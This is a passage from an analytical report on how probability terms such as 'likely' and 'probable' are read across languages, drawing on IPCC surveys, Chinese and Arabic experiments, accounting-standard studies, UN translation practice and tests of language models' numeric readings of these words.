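Ho and colleagues took their British and Australian samples from a much larger survey in 17 languages, whose results Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson published in 2014. It covered 25 samples and produced almost 11,000 valid responses, according to Budescu. Participants in 24 countries each read eight sentences from IPCC reports, which used "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". For each sentence, they estimated the probability it was meant to convey and gave a lower and an upper bound.

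The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group read the sentences as the IPCC prints them, along with the IPCC's table of definitions. The other read them in the word-plus-number format. The table below shows the consistency rates.

| Term | Words with a separate table | Word plus number |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
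| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than their official definitions. Fordham University, where Budescu teaches, reported that the vast majority of participants understood "very likely" to mean around 70%. Harris and colleagues also found a median of around 70% in China, so Chinese readers may not be unusual in how they interpret the term.

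The numbers helped in all the samples. They roughly doubled the consistency rate for "very likely" and "very unlikely", the two terms with the narrowest ranges. Participants who saw the numbers also distinguished better between the terms and gave narrower bounds. Their readings differed less between languages, which makes sense because a number means the same thing in every language and gives the reader of a poor translation a second clue to the intended meaning. Budescu's summary does not state how large the differences between languages were or how much they shrank.

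Even with the numbers in front of them, people gave an estimate outside the official range 60% of the time. The researchers had stressed that they were not asking for participants' own opinions, but Budescu suggested to Verma, Howgego and Padma, who covered the survey for the news site SciDev.Net, that some people could not fully suppress their beliefs about the climate. Someone who doubts that heat waves will become more frequent may give a low number regardless of the probability stated in the sentence.

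IPCC authors disagreed about how to respond to the survey. Shreekant Gupta, who had helped lead a chapter on risk and uncertainty, told SciDev.Net that the IPCC should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, an author of the summary on reducing emissions, saw no need for change. He said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had "raised any serious objection". But a lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood the terms in the same way. A delegate who reads "likely" as 50% has no reason to object if the discussion never reveals that another delegate reads it as 80%.

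The survey also provides little evidence about any single official translation. The IPCC has official texts in only six languages, so at least 11 of the survey's 17 languages had no official wording to test. Budescu's summary does not list the languages, so it is unclear whether Arabic and Russian were among them. An average over many languages could hide a serious fault in one translation.

### How much depends on the chosen word

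Harris and colleagues could not tell whether the Chinese results came from the IPCC's choice of words (a translation effect) or from the readers (a language-culture effect). Better wording could remove a translation effect but not a language-culture effect.

For *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022) recruited 250 people online, 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. Participants imagined a game in which a player draws a tile at random and wins a prize if it is orange.

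In the drawing task, participants read a phrase describing their chance of winning, such as "highly likely". They then coloured squares on a grid of 100 until the share of orange squares matched the phrase. In the naming task, they saw 19 grids, from 5% to 95% orange, and chose the phrase that best described each one. They could also type their own phrase.

The researchers started from 18 English phrases, most of them from a list that the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent drew up in the 1960s. Three native speakers translated the phrases into each of the other languages, and they often disagreed. All three chose the same translation for eight phrases in French, eight in German, three in Arabic and one in Mandarin. For eight phrases, the three Mandarin translators gave three different answers.

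Other Mandarin speakers explained that Mandarin has a group of words matching English terms such as "probable" and "likely", but people use the Mandarin words more or less interchangeably. The choice then depends on the translator's taste. If a body gives each document to a different translator, two findings with the same English term could easily end up with different Chinese ones.

In the drawing task, 13 of the 18 phrases produced a significant difference between at least two of the languages. The five exceptions included "almost certain" and "chances about even". The table shows some of the largest differences from English.

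| English phrase | Translation | Average drawing compared with English (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | French *possible* | −20 |
| Likely | German *möglich* ("possible") | −26 |
| Likely | Mandarin 或许 ("perhaps") | −24 |
| Probable | Mandarin 可能 | −22 |
| Highly likely | German *sehr wahrscheinlich* ("very probable") | +11 |
| Highly likely | Mandarin 极有可能 ("extremely possible") | +13 |
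| Implausible | Mandarin 难以置信 ("hard to believe") | +27 |

The French and German results for "likely" reflect the list of terms more than differences between readers. English has two common words, "likely" and "probable", where French and German mostly have one. The translators used that one word for "probable" and the word for "possible" for "likely", so it is not surprising that people drew fewer orange squares. The IPCC's scale has no separate term "probable", so its French translators could avoid the problem by using *probable* for "likely". In the experiment, French *probable* did not differ significantly from English "probable".

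The result for 可能 is more worrying, because this is the IPCC's official Chinese term for "likely". On average, participants coloured 22 fewer squares for it than English speakers did for "probable". Their drawings fell below the 55–85% range that Kent proposed for words of this kind. Rakotondravony and colleagues found much the same low value for 可能 as Harris and colleagues, despite using different readers, a different task and a shared context.

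Other Mandarin phrases worked better. Participants gave 极有可能 a higher value than English speakers gave "highly likely". The experiment translated "almost certain", one of the five stable phrases, as 几乎确定, which the IPCC uses for "virtually certain". 不太可能, the everyday Chinese for "unlikely", did not differ significantly from "improbable", which supports using it in place of 不可能. However, with only 50 people per language, the experiment could easily have missed differences of a few percentage points.

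The strangest result was for 难以置信. The middle half of the answers spanned 91 percentage points, because some participants coloured almost no squares and others coloured almost all. Chinese speakers also use the phrase for good news that seems too good to be true, so some participants may have taken it to mean an amazing chance of winning. A translation can divide readers into two groups with such different interpretations that the average answer represents neither group.

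The Arabic results are hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. According to its text, the drawings for محتمل ("probable") and من المحتمل ("probably") were lower than the English ones, but it reports these differences, of 15 and 10 points, with a plus sign, which means "higher" for the other languages. The text is probably right, because statistical software often subtracts groups in alphabetical order, and "English minus Arabic" would be positive when the Arabic value is lower. Neither expression is on the IPCC's Arabic scale. The scale's word for "likely", مرجح, did not differ significantly from the English.

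The study also compared the same people's answers in the drawing and naming tasks. When they read "almost no chance", they typically coloured very few squares, but they accepted the same phrase for grids with more orange. In general, the values people drew for a phrase were more extreme than the values they used it to describe. The design may explain part of this difference, since the grids in the naming task never showed less than 5% or more than 95%. The difference still matters for official findings, because inspectors start with a probability and look for a word, as in the naming task, while readers start with the word and infer a probability, as in the drawing task. An inspector and a reader can therefore arrive at different numbers even when they speak the same language.

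Bocklisch, Georg and colleagues (2013), in *Do You Mean What You Say?*, compared German with Spanish, which was not in that experiment. They asked 147 German speakers and 21 Spanish speakers for the typical, lowest and highest values of 12 expressions, shown without surrounding sentences. Four of the Spanish expressions are also IPCC terms, but the study did not use the IPCC's definitions.

| Spanish expression | IPCC range | Average typical value, Spanish | Average typical value, German equivalent |
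|---|---|---|---|
| *muy probable* | 90–100% | 86% | 86% |
| *probable* | 66–100% | 59% | 72% |
| *improbable* | 0–33% | 14% | 14% |
| *muy improbable* | 0–10% | 9% | 7% |

Speakers of the different languages interpreted most of the expressions similarly. The averages differed most for *probable*, the IPCC's Spanish term for "likely". The Spanish average was 12.5 points below the German one and also below the official minimum of 66%. The researchers called this only a tendency, because the membership functions of the two words overlapped considerably. But the standard deviations they report imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for the difference, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance, even with so few Spanish speakers.

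The clearest difference, by the researchers' own measure, was for "certain". The averages were close, at 98% in Spanish and 94% in German, but the Spanish answers were so tightly grouped that the two membership functions hardly overlapped.

The Spanish result for *probable* needs to be tested in a larger sample, especially as most of the participants were students and the Spanish speakers were seven years older on average. If it is confirmed, a translation can convey a different probability from the original even when no reviewer would object to it, since *probable* is the obvious Spanish word for "likely".

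### Vocabulary and habits of thought

Some researchers suspect that the differences have a deeper cause than the choice of individual words. In 1999, Lai-Yin Lau and Rob Ranyard asked Chinese and English speakers to express probabilities in words. According to Harris and colleagues, the Chinese speakers produced fewer expressions and used them less precisely and less consistently. They used 可能 for probabilities from 20% to 95%.

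Harris and colleagues point out that if Chinese has fewer probability words, translators may struggle to find a better one than 可能. Translators could still use a longer phrase, as the Japanese translators of the IPCC's summary did.

The naming task of Rakotondravony and colleagues supports only half of this account. Mandarin speakers did use the fewest expressions, with an average of 8.1 different phrases per grid, while Arabic speakers used 10.9. For the grid that was 40% orange, Mandarin speakers used seven of their 18 phrases and Arabic speakers used 15 of their 17. Mandarin speakers also typed a phrase of their own only 14 times, compared with 99 times for English speakers and 145 for French speakers.

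When people choose from fewer phrases to describe the same picture, they agree more. A small vocabulary may therefore help readers understand each other. Some of the agreement may also come from participants avoiding weak translations. One participant complained that 貌似可信, the translation of "plausible", was not a good Chinese expression and that even a native speaker couldn't fully understand it.

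Older research proposes that cultures differ in probabilistic thinking, the habit of treating uncertainty as a matter of degree. *Cultural differences in probabilistic thinking* brought together work from Britain, Hong Kong, Indonesia and Malaysia, and reported that British students distinguished more finely between degrees of uncertainty than Asian students did, in both words and numbers. Neither the number of probability expressions in Indonesian nor the Malay students' grasp of English ones could explain the difference.

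Wright and Phillips (1980), in *Cultural variation in probabilistic thinking*, found that the difference in probabilistic thinking between people raised in Asian and British cultures outweighed the effects of religion, occupation and sex. Lau and Ranyard (2005), in *Chinese and English probabilistic thinking and risk taking in gambling*, gave a questionnaire and an imaginary horse race to 120 people, some of them gamblers. The Chinese participants showed less probabilistic thinking and placed riskier bets than the English participants.

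If these results apply to readers of official reports, better wording alone would not close the gap. But the studies measured how people think about uncertain events in general, not how they read a defined term in a scientific text. Two of them are more than 40 years old, and they treat people from very different Asian societies as one group.

Some evidence suggests that culture does not have a strong effect on reading. In *The Interpretation Of In Context Verbal Probability Expressions*, Mohd Salleh, Gardner and colleagues compared how Chinese and English accounting students at British universities interpreted the same English terms. Native language and culture made no significant difference. However, the Chinese students had chosen to study in Britain and may have picked up English habits there.

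### Why the two largest projects seem to disagree

The large gap that Harris and colleagues emphasize between two languages is compatible with the pattern that Budescu emphasizes across 17. Harris and colleagues also found regressive readings in both of their countries. Budescu found that numbers made readings more similar across languages, which implies that readings differed more without the numbers.

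Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the two teams report their results. Harris and colleagues mainly compare the estimates themselves, while Budescu relies on the consistency rate. Suppose one group of readers puts "likely" at 50% and another at 65%. The difference is large, but both groups have a consistency rate of zero because both answers fall below 66%.

Harris and colleagues also calculated consistency rates, and the gap between their British and Chinese readers looks much less dramatic on that measure. Their studies shared four terms with the international survey. For "very likely", the British advantage was significant only in the parks, and for "unlikely", only among the students. For "very unlikely", it was not significant among the students, and Chinese readers did better in the parks. "Likely" was the only one of the four for which British readers agreed with the IPCC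 significantly more often in both studies. "Virtually certain" also showed a significant gap in both, but the survey did not include it.

Missing context may explain some of the remaining differences, but it is unlikely to have created the Chinese gap. Harris and colleagues showed people isolated words. In *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019) warn that people who see no context may invent their own, which could make their answers more scattered. They therefore put 29 Dutch phrases into everyday sentences, such as one about a fully booked hotel. The answers of 881 Dutch speakers still varied widely, and the choice of sentence had no systematic effect. The tile game also gave everyone the same context, and 可能 still received a low value.

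The international survey may have missed a difference between languages, however, because its sentences were about climate, and most people already have an opinion about heat waves. A Chinese reader who finds 很可能 ("very likely") rather weak may still choose a higher number because they believe heat waves will become more frequent. If readers in different countries hold similar beliefs about the climate, their estimates will look similar even when the words differ in strength. Budescu's explanation for the low consistency rates, that beliefs influence the estimates, makes this more plausible.

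Definitions probably matter less. Everyone in the survey who read the words without numbers had the IPCC's table, and nobody in the experiments by Harris and colleagues did. A shared table could make answers more alike across languages, but in the Illinois experiment, access to the table changed people's readings only slightly. Harris and colleagues accept that a table and a climate context might have reduced the difference they found, though they doubt either would have changed their main conclusions.

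The choice of participants affects the size of the gap, as the change from students to park visitors shows. But it cannot easily explain the low value given to 可能, because Chinese students, visitors to a park in Jinan and Mandarin speakers online all gave similar answers. The online result is a useful check because both Chinese samples in the work by Harris and colleagues came from one province.

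The wording remains the best explanation for the largest differences. It explains why 可能 was weak in every study that tested it, and why some other Chinese phrases did much better with the same kinds of readers. A general cultural tendency would not easily explain why Mandarin speakers gave 极有可能 a higher value than English speakers gave "highly likely".

An experiment could more directly separate the effect of wording from the effect of how readers think about chance. Researchers could show Chinese readers the same sentences with either 可能 or a phrase such as 可能性较高 ("the possibility is fairly high"), without definitions. If the wording causes the lower estimates, the new phrase should raise them to about the level of the English "likely". If estimates stayed near 50%, the cause would more probably be how the readers think about chance, and a new translation would do little to correct it.

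## What studies of accountants show about translation and culture

Accounting researchers have tried to separate the effect of translated wording from the effect of the reader. Accountants make good test subjects because their rules depend on probability words. Under IAS 37, the international standard on uncertain debts, a company facing a lawsuit must record a liability if it is "probable" that it will have to pay. If the chance is lower, it must describe the case in the notes to its accounts, unless the chance is "remote". A company that hopes to win money in court may record it as an asset only when the income is "virtually certain".

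Professionals in more than 100 countries and territories apply International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), many of them in an official translation. In their joint study *Accounting Judgments on Terms of Likelihood in IFRS* (2015), the Australian and Korean accounting standards boards (AASB and KASB) counted about 32 terms of likelihood in the standards. Most of these terms are undefined. In IAS 37, "probable" means "more likely than not", but that meaning applies only within that standard. Because the terms are not calibrated, researchers can't calculate a consistency rate and instead compare groups of readers with one another.

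Accountants who share a language also disagree about what probability words mean. *A Study of Uncertainty Expressions in Australian Accounting and Auditing Standards* (Patel, Warnakulasuriya and Psaros, 2003) found a fairly high degree of variation among Australian auditors. A difference between two languages therefore matters only if it stands out against the ordinary disagreement within each.

In two early studies, Davidson and Chrisman compared English terms with their French translations in international standards (1993) and Canadian standards (1994), and found differences. But the readers each used their own language, so, as in the British–Chinese experiments, the differences could come from either the words or the readers.

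### An experiment with three groups

Doupnik and Richter (2003), in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, separated the two causes by adding a group of German-speaking accountants who read the English terms. The figures below come from the 2000 working paper version of the study.

Doupnik and Richter took 16 English expressions from the international standards of the time, together with their German translations. Some English expressions had two or three German equivalents, which made 21 pairs. They sent questionnaires to certified public accountants in the United States and to their counterparts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each participant gave one probability for each expression. Some of the German speakers received the German terms, some the English terms, and some the German terms followed by the English ones. Doupnik and Richter excluded anyone who answered illogically,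 for example by giving "unlikely" a higher probability than "likely".

| Comparison | Same for both groups | Different | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans reading English and German speakers reading English | words | readers | language-culture effect |
| German speakers reading English and German speakers reading German | readers' background | words | translation effect |
| Americans reading English and German speakers reading German | neither | words and readers | combined effect |

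Americans, for example, put "virtually certain" at 91.8% on average. German speakers who read the same English words put it at 86.2%, a language-culture effect of 5.5 percentage points. German speakers who read the translation, *so gut wie sicher* ("as good as certain"), put it at 91.9%, a translation effect of about the same size in the opposite direction. The two effects cancel out, as Doupnik and Richter point out, so an American reading the English text and a German reading the German text would apply almost the same threshold.

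Americans reading English and German speakers reading German gave significantly different answers for eight of the pairs. The table lists those eight and the two pairs for which the effects cancelled out.

| English | German | Significant difference between the two native-language groups? | Cause, according to Doupnik and Richter |
|---|---|---|---|
| expected | *voraussichtlich*; *erwartet* | yes, for both | language-culture |
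| not expected | *nicht erwartet* | yes | language-culture |
| not probable | *nicht wahrscheinlich* | yes | language-culture |
| no longer probable | *nicht mehr erwartet*; *nicht mehr wahrscheinlich* | yes, for both | language-culture |
| assurance | *Gewissheit* ("certainty") | yes | both |
| seriously in question | *sehr zweifelhaft* ("very doubtful") | yes | translation |
| virtually certain | *so gut wie sicher* | no | both, cancelling out |
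| remote | *Wahrscheinlichkeit äußerst gering* ("probability extremely small") | no | both, cancelling out |

The table does not include "probable" or "likely", two of the most important thresholds, because the two native-language groups did not differ significantly on any German translation of either word.

The choice of phrase sometimes mattered where the translators had used several German phrases for one English term. Doupnik and Richter found that German speakers assigned different probabilities to the three translations of "no longer probable", and only *voraussichtlich nicht mehr* matched the probability that Americans assigned to the English phrase. An accountant's duty could therefore depend on which translation was used in the relevant paragraph.

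The language-culture effect appeared in nine of the 16 English expressions, and the translation effect in only four of the 21 pairs. Doupnik and Richter concluded that the language-culture effect was more widespread and harder to deal with, so the standard-setters might have to stop using vague expressions altogether.

This conclusion is less secure than the design suggests, because the Americans and the German speakers differed in more than language and culture. Most of the Americans said they were unfamiliar with the international standards and never used them, while few of the German speakers said this. Some of the "language-culture effect" could therefore come from differences in experience with the standards, and the sample included too few experienced Americans for the researchers to check.

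### Reading in a second language

The German speakers who read the English terms were also working in a foreign language. Someone who is unsure how strong a foreign word is may cautiously choose a number nearer to 50%. This caution would look like a translation effect when researchers compare these readers with other Germans, and like a language-culture effect when they compare them with Americans.

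The best evidence for a second-language effect comes from 31 German speakers who rated both the German and the English terms. Doupnik and Richter found significant differences for eight pairs, and in all eight the German term received the more extreme probability. If the translators' choice of words were the only cause, some of the German terms would probably have been less extreme than the English ones. A second-language effect would also explain the results for "virtually certain" more simply. The two groups reading their own language agreed, and only the group reading a foreign language gave a lower number, so there may have been one effect rather than two that happened to cancel out.

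It cannot explain everything, however, because the Americans and the German speakers differed on "expected", "not probable" and two translations of "no longer probable" even when each group read its own language.

The Korean–Australian study found the same pattern with a very different language. The two boards surveyed 197 Australian accountants in English and 464 Korean accountants, 220 of whom answered in English and 244 in Korean. Participants gave the lowest and highest probability that each of 14 terms could cover. The table shows the average midpoints for nine terms presented without context. The Australian figures combine auditors and company accountants, weighted by group size.

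| English term | Australians reading English | Koreans reading English | Koreans reading Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 94.7% | 89.8% | 94.4% |
| Highly probable | 86.6% | 81.8% | 90.5% |
| Reasonably certain | 83.6% | 88.3% | 94.4% |
| Probable | 72.4% | 61.4% | 78.1% |
| Likely | 71.9% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Possible | 50.0% | 58.4% | 36.2% |
| Unlikely | 21.6% | 27.3% | 21.9% |
| Highly unlikely | 14.8% | 20.6% | 10.5% |
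| Remote | 7.7% | 13.9% | 9.4% |

The Koreans who read English and those who read Korean differed significantly on 11 of the 14 terms. In all 11 cases, the average for the Korean term was further from 50%. For "virtually certain", "unlikely" and "remote", the Koreans reading Korean were close to the Australians, and the Koreans reading English were the outliers, as the Germans reading English had been.

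AASB and KASB let the Korean participants choose their language, so the two Korean groups may have differed in other ways. Those who chose English presumably read it well, yet they still gave "probable" a value 11 points lower than the Australians did.

A fourth group, English speakers reading the foreign terms, would make it easier to isolate the effect of a second language. If Americans who had learned German also gave German terms values closer to 50% than native speakers did, the cause would be the second language and not German culture. *Limits of a Second Language* (Arnulf, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compared four such groups in a study of communication in management teams: Chinese people with and without English, and Westerners with and without Chinese.

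The effect may fade with practice, which could explain why Mohd Salleh and colleagues found no significant difference between Chinese and English students in Britain.

### One phrase for two terms

The Korean standards use the same phrase, 가능성이 높은 ("the possibility is high"), for both "probable" and "likely". This does little harm, since accountants reading in English barely distinguished the two words. The Australians gave them almost the same value, and the American accountants in the earlier study put them at 71.4% and 70.9%.

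"Virtually certain" and "reasonably certain" also share a Korean phrase, which Koreans read as about 94%. Australians put the two terms 11 percentage points apart, so a Korean company would need stronger evidence than an Australian one to satisfy a rule that requires reasonable certainty.

The Korean standards translate "probable" as "the possibility is high" and "unlikely" as "the possibility is low", using 가능성, the Korean form of the Chinese word 可能性. The Japanese government's translation of the IPCC summary uses similar wording. Korean accountants put "the possibility is high" at 78% and "the possibility is low" at 22%, while Chinese readers put 可能 at about 50%. These figures come from different languages and different kinds of people, but they suggest that a Chinese phrase built like the Korean one for "probable" could express "likely" well.

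The difference between 72% for Australians and 78% for Koreans could still change a company's accounts. Suppose a company puts the chance that its new software will bring in money at 65%. Under the standard on intangible assets, it can record the development costs as an asset only if such income is "probable". On average, the lowest probability that accountants accepted as "probable" was 60% in Australia and 68% in Korea, so a typical Australian accountant would consider the condition met and a typical Korean accountant would not.

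The boards' final report confirmed the preliminary findings, according to IAS Plus' *KASB and AASB publish final study on the influence of cultural background* (2016). The report recommended that standard-setters use fewer terms and consider translation while drafting the English.

### Professional caution and context

Because accountants read these words in rules, Doupnik and Richter (2004) tested American and German accountants again in *The impact of culture on the interpretation of "in context" verbal probability expressions*, this time with terms in accounting contexts. The two groups differed significantly on several terms. The Germans were usually more conservative, including in how they read "probable" in various contexts.

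Conservatism in accounting means being slower to count gains than losses. A conservative accountant requires a higher probability to record an asset than to record a liability, so the same person can set a different threshold for the same word in each case. The Korean–Australian study found a small difference of this kind. Koreans put "probable" at 74.7% in a rule about recording an asset and 70.9% in a rule about recording a liability. The Australian figures were 63.6% and 62.0%.

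Other passages had a much larger effect on the Korean readers. On average, they interpreted 가능성이 높은 as 74.7% where it translated "probable" in the standard on intangible assets, but as 57.7% where it translated "likely" in the standard on assets that have lost value. The Korean words were identical, so neither the translation nor the readers' culture can explain the 17-point gap.

The Korean for "remote" also gave a surprising result. In the rule on whether to disclose a possible liability, Koreans put it at 26.8%, compared with 11.3% for Australians reading the English. The Korean standards use two different phrases for "remote", which AASB and KASB suggest could have contributed. But the phrase in this rule averaged only 9.4% when Koreans read it on its own, so the passage itself must have raised the figure. The rule requires disclosure unless the chance of payment is remote, and some readers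 may have reversed the condition. If accountants apply the rule as they answered the survey, some Korean companies could leave out lawsuits that Australian companies would disclose.

A fixed list of terms can ensure that the same phrase appears each time, but these results show that readers may still assign it a different probability when the consequences or the sentence structure change.

### How the IFRS Foundation controls translations

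The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the board that writes the standards, supervises translation closely. Its predecessor set up an official process in 1997. The current rules are in the IFRS Foundation's *Licensing Policy for Reproduction and Translation of IFRS Standards for Adoption* (2023). They allow only one translation per language, so that countries with a common language use the same text. A national partner, such as a standard-setting board or an accounting institute, carries out the work in a set order:

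1. The Foundation makes a list of key terms from the English text.
2. Translators translate the key terms.
3. A committee of experts in financial reporting agrees on the translated terms and may add others to the list.
4. The translators use the agreed terms to translate the whole text. The Foundation recommends software that stores earlier translations and suggests them when the same sentence comes up again.
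5. The committee reviews the draft, and the Foundation approves the final version.

So the experts settle the difficult words before anyone translates a full paragraph. Committee members must be native speakers of the target language, speak fluent English and know the subject well. The committee's coordinator decides when members can't agree and tells the Foundation which English wording is hard to translate. Foundation staff can ask the people who work on the standards what the English means. None of these steps appears in the IPCC's account of its own translations.

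Countries can add further checks. According to the IFRS Foundation, a peer reviewer in Korea receives the English and Korean texts side by side in a table and talks to the translator about any problems. The Korean board also published its first full translation for public comment before completing it in 2007.

The system is still in use. In February, the IFRS Foundation (2026) announced new translations of its documents in several languages, including Albanian, Arabic and Azeri. The English version remains authoritative, and the national partner, not the Foundation, is responsible for translation quality.

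The evidence on how well this works is mixed. The Korean board followed the Foundation's process and still ended up with one phrase for two terms of different strength and two phrases for "remote". Some mergers of terms may be unavoidable, but a reviewer with a complete list of the terms could have caught the two translations of "remote". Evans and Baskerville (2011) drew on a survey whose respondents included authors, and concluded in *The Darkening Glass* that translation problems with the standards affect both accounting practice and education.

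The rules also do not require anyone to ask ordinary users what probability they understand by a term, although that test would matter most for probability words. Experts compare the translation with the English, and an expert who knows that 가능성이 거의 확실한 stands for "reasonably certain" may not notice that other accountants will read it as 94%. A survey of a few hundred accountants revealed the problem, and the Foundation could have run one before it approved the text.

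### From accountants to diplomats and inspectors

Accountants estimate the chance of an event and then decide whether it is high enough to count as "probable", whereas diplomats reading a breach finding see only the word. The accounting evidence therefore applies most directly to the text of an agreement. If an AI agreement required a state to admit inspectors whenever a violation was "probable", officials in two countries could agree from the same evidence that the probability was 65% and still disagree about whether the state had to admit them.

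Diplomats often work in English even when their own language is an official one, especially if the English text appears first. If they read English as the German and Korean accountants did, they will take strong terms in the findings to be weaker than intended. The Korean accountants gave "highly probable" a value 9 points lower in English than in Korean. The gap could be larger for a delegate who is less fluent than these volunteers, though one who has worked in English for years may read much as a native speaker does.

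Expert knowledge is not enough to prevent such differences. Accountants apply the same standards year after year and have auditors to check their work, yet they still differ by country and language. Most diplomats would see a breach finding only occasionally and have less chance to learn how its writers use their terms. Inspectors are better placed because one organization could train them together on a single numerical scale. Some accountants in the Korean–Australian survey asked for percentage ranges in their own standards.

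Diplomats also have a stake in how a probability word is read, whereas the accountants in these surveys gained nothing by reading "probable" as 60% instead of 70%. Evans, Baskerville and Nara (2015), in *Colliding Worlds*, argue that ambiguity in translation can help countries adopt common accounting rules but that people can also exploit it when applying them. They add that the problem gets too little attention partly because it hardly affects the most powerful parties. In accounting, those parties mostly read the English original, but in a dispute over an AI agreement, a powerful state might rely on a translation.

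The accounting studies cover few of the languages that matter to the United Nations. Davidson and Chrisman tested French, but the larger studies tested German and Korean. We can't assume that the differences would be the same size in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish. Researchers could use the three-group design for those languages, preferably with diplomats and inspectors as the readers and a fourth group of people who had learned the foreign language.

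## What machine translation and language models do to probability words

UN translators work in a program called eLUNa, which the United Nations' *gText* page describes. When the UN has translated a sentence before, eLUNa retrieves the earlier translation. For a new sentence, it offers a machine translation in any of the six official languages. It also recognizes entries from UNTERM, the UN's terminology database. A probability word in an official text may therefore come from the translator, a machine or an earlier document.

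The United Nations' *Plan de conferencias* (2025), the Spanish version of a yearly report on meetings and documents, includes an outside expert's conclusion that eLUNa has improved both quality and productivity. The expert assessed translation in general, not probability words, and recommended more use of machine translation and advanced AI. The UN was then still assessing what AI could do for its language services. In September 2026 the United Nations' *General Assembly* adopted a resolution on multilingualism that, according to its sponsor, Andorra, encourages machine translation and AI-assisted drafting under "appropriate human oversight". Machine translation is thus routine at the UN, but it is unclear how much its translators use language models.

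Human checking of translations has declined. In revision, a second translator compares the draft with the original. The table adds up figures from the UN's offices in New York, Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi, given in a supplement to the *Report of the Secretary-General on the pattern of conferences (A/80/94)* (2025).

| Language | Words translated, 2024 (millions) | Words revised, 2019 (millions) | Words revised, 2024 (millions) |
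|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 38.2 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| Chinese | 38.2 | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| English | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| French | 54.1 | 18.1 | 6.9 |
| Russian | 44.1 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| Spanish | 41.0 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Total | 222.2 | 59.4 | 24.5 |

Revision fell by 59% in five years, while translation fell by only about a tenth. The revision figures cover only in-house translations, so they don't give the exact share of text that a second person checked. Some translators revise their own work, and New York began assessing the quality of self-revised translations only in 2024. None of this applies to the IPCC's summaries, which the WMO translates, but a breach finding could easily go through the UN's own translation system.

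UNTERM, the UN terminology database, offers limited protection against mistranslating probability words. It has about 680,000 entries, and UN translators are responsible for standardizing terms across the six official languages. This works well for treaty names, but many UN documents also use "likely" in its ordinary sense, so software cannot determine from the word alone whether to use the calibrated translation.

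### Wrong strength and inconsistent wording

Machine translation can change the probability that a calibrated term expresses by using a stronger or weaker word. Suppose a system translates "likely" in "It is likely that the company exceeded the limit" as 很可能. The Chinese sentence is fluent, but 很可能 means "very likely" on the IPCC's Chinese scale, so the minimum probability rises from 66% to 90%.

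Machine translation can also translate the same term in several ways. Many systems work sentence by sentence, so the choice in paragraph 3 doesn't affect paragraph 9. "Likely" might become 可能 in one and 很可能 in the other. Human translators make this mistake too, as the IPCC's Arabic summary shows.

Making translations consistent does not make them accurate. A program that always translated "unlikely" as 不可能 ("impossible") would be consistent but wrong. Reusing old translations can cause this, because an error in an earlier document is repeated whenever the same sentence appears again. Near matches are also risky. If the stored sentence has "very likely" and the new one has "likely", a hurried translator may accept the old translation without noticing that the new sentence lacks "very".

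### The numbers language models give to English terms

Language models can translate too, but most research on how they handle probability words has used English alone. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models from six companies, from small ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested 11 terms: four positive ones ("likely", "very likely", "probable" and "almost certain"), three negative ones ("unlikely", "very unlikely" and "improbable"), and "certain", "impossible", "possible" and "even chance". They asked each model ten times for the probability, from 0 to 100, that each term expressed, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

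On average, the models put the terms in the same order as people did, and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people to both positive and negative terms. The gap was about 2 percentage points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but this difference was of borderline statistical significance, and it was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

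If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its readers do, they will underestimate the risk it describes. In a text that follows the IPCC's scale, even a model that matched ordinary readers perfectly would misuse "very likely", because people put the phrase at about 85% and the IPCC's minimum is 90%. The researchers did not give the models an official scale, though a translator's instructions could include one.

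Asking for explanations usually made each model's answers more stable, but it made the models differ more from one another. It also produced some strange errors. In one trial, GPT-5.4 nano put "impossible" at 90%. In several others, GPT-OSS 20B estimated the probability that anyone would type the words of the question instead of rating the term.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the models used words consistently. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a matching word or phrase. In a separate question, they asked what probability that word expressed. The roundtrip error is the difference between this probability and the original number. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points. They repeated the procedure five times for each of 30 sampled numbers, so they could also measure how often a model changed its word for the same number.

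| Model | Average roundtrip error (points) | Different words in five attempts at the same number (approximate average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20.7 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 2.2 |

The larger models did much better. GPT-5.4 almost always chose the same word for the same number, while Gemma4 8B used about three different words in five attempts. Mistral-7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. A news site or ministry therefore takes a greater risk translating a finding with a small, cheap model than with a leading one.

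This is still indirect evidence about translation, because a model can translate "unlikely" without converting it into a number. It could choose the right Chinese phrase just because the two often appear together in translated texts.

A different problem arises if a model drafts the finding itself. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* compares the probability words in models' answers with how often the answers were right. The researchers converted the words into numbers with a table of 115 English expressions, based on human ratings. On a set of science questions, these numbers separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones better than two standard methods did. On school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance. An inspector should therefore not copy "likely" from a model's draft as if it were a calibrated term.

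### Differences between languages

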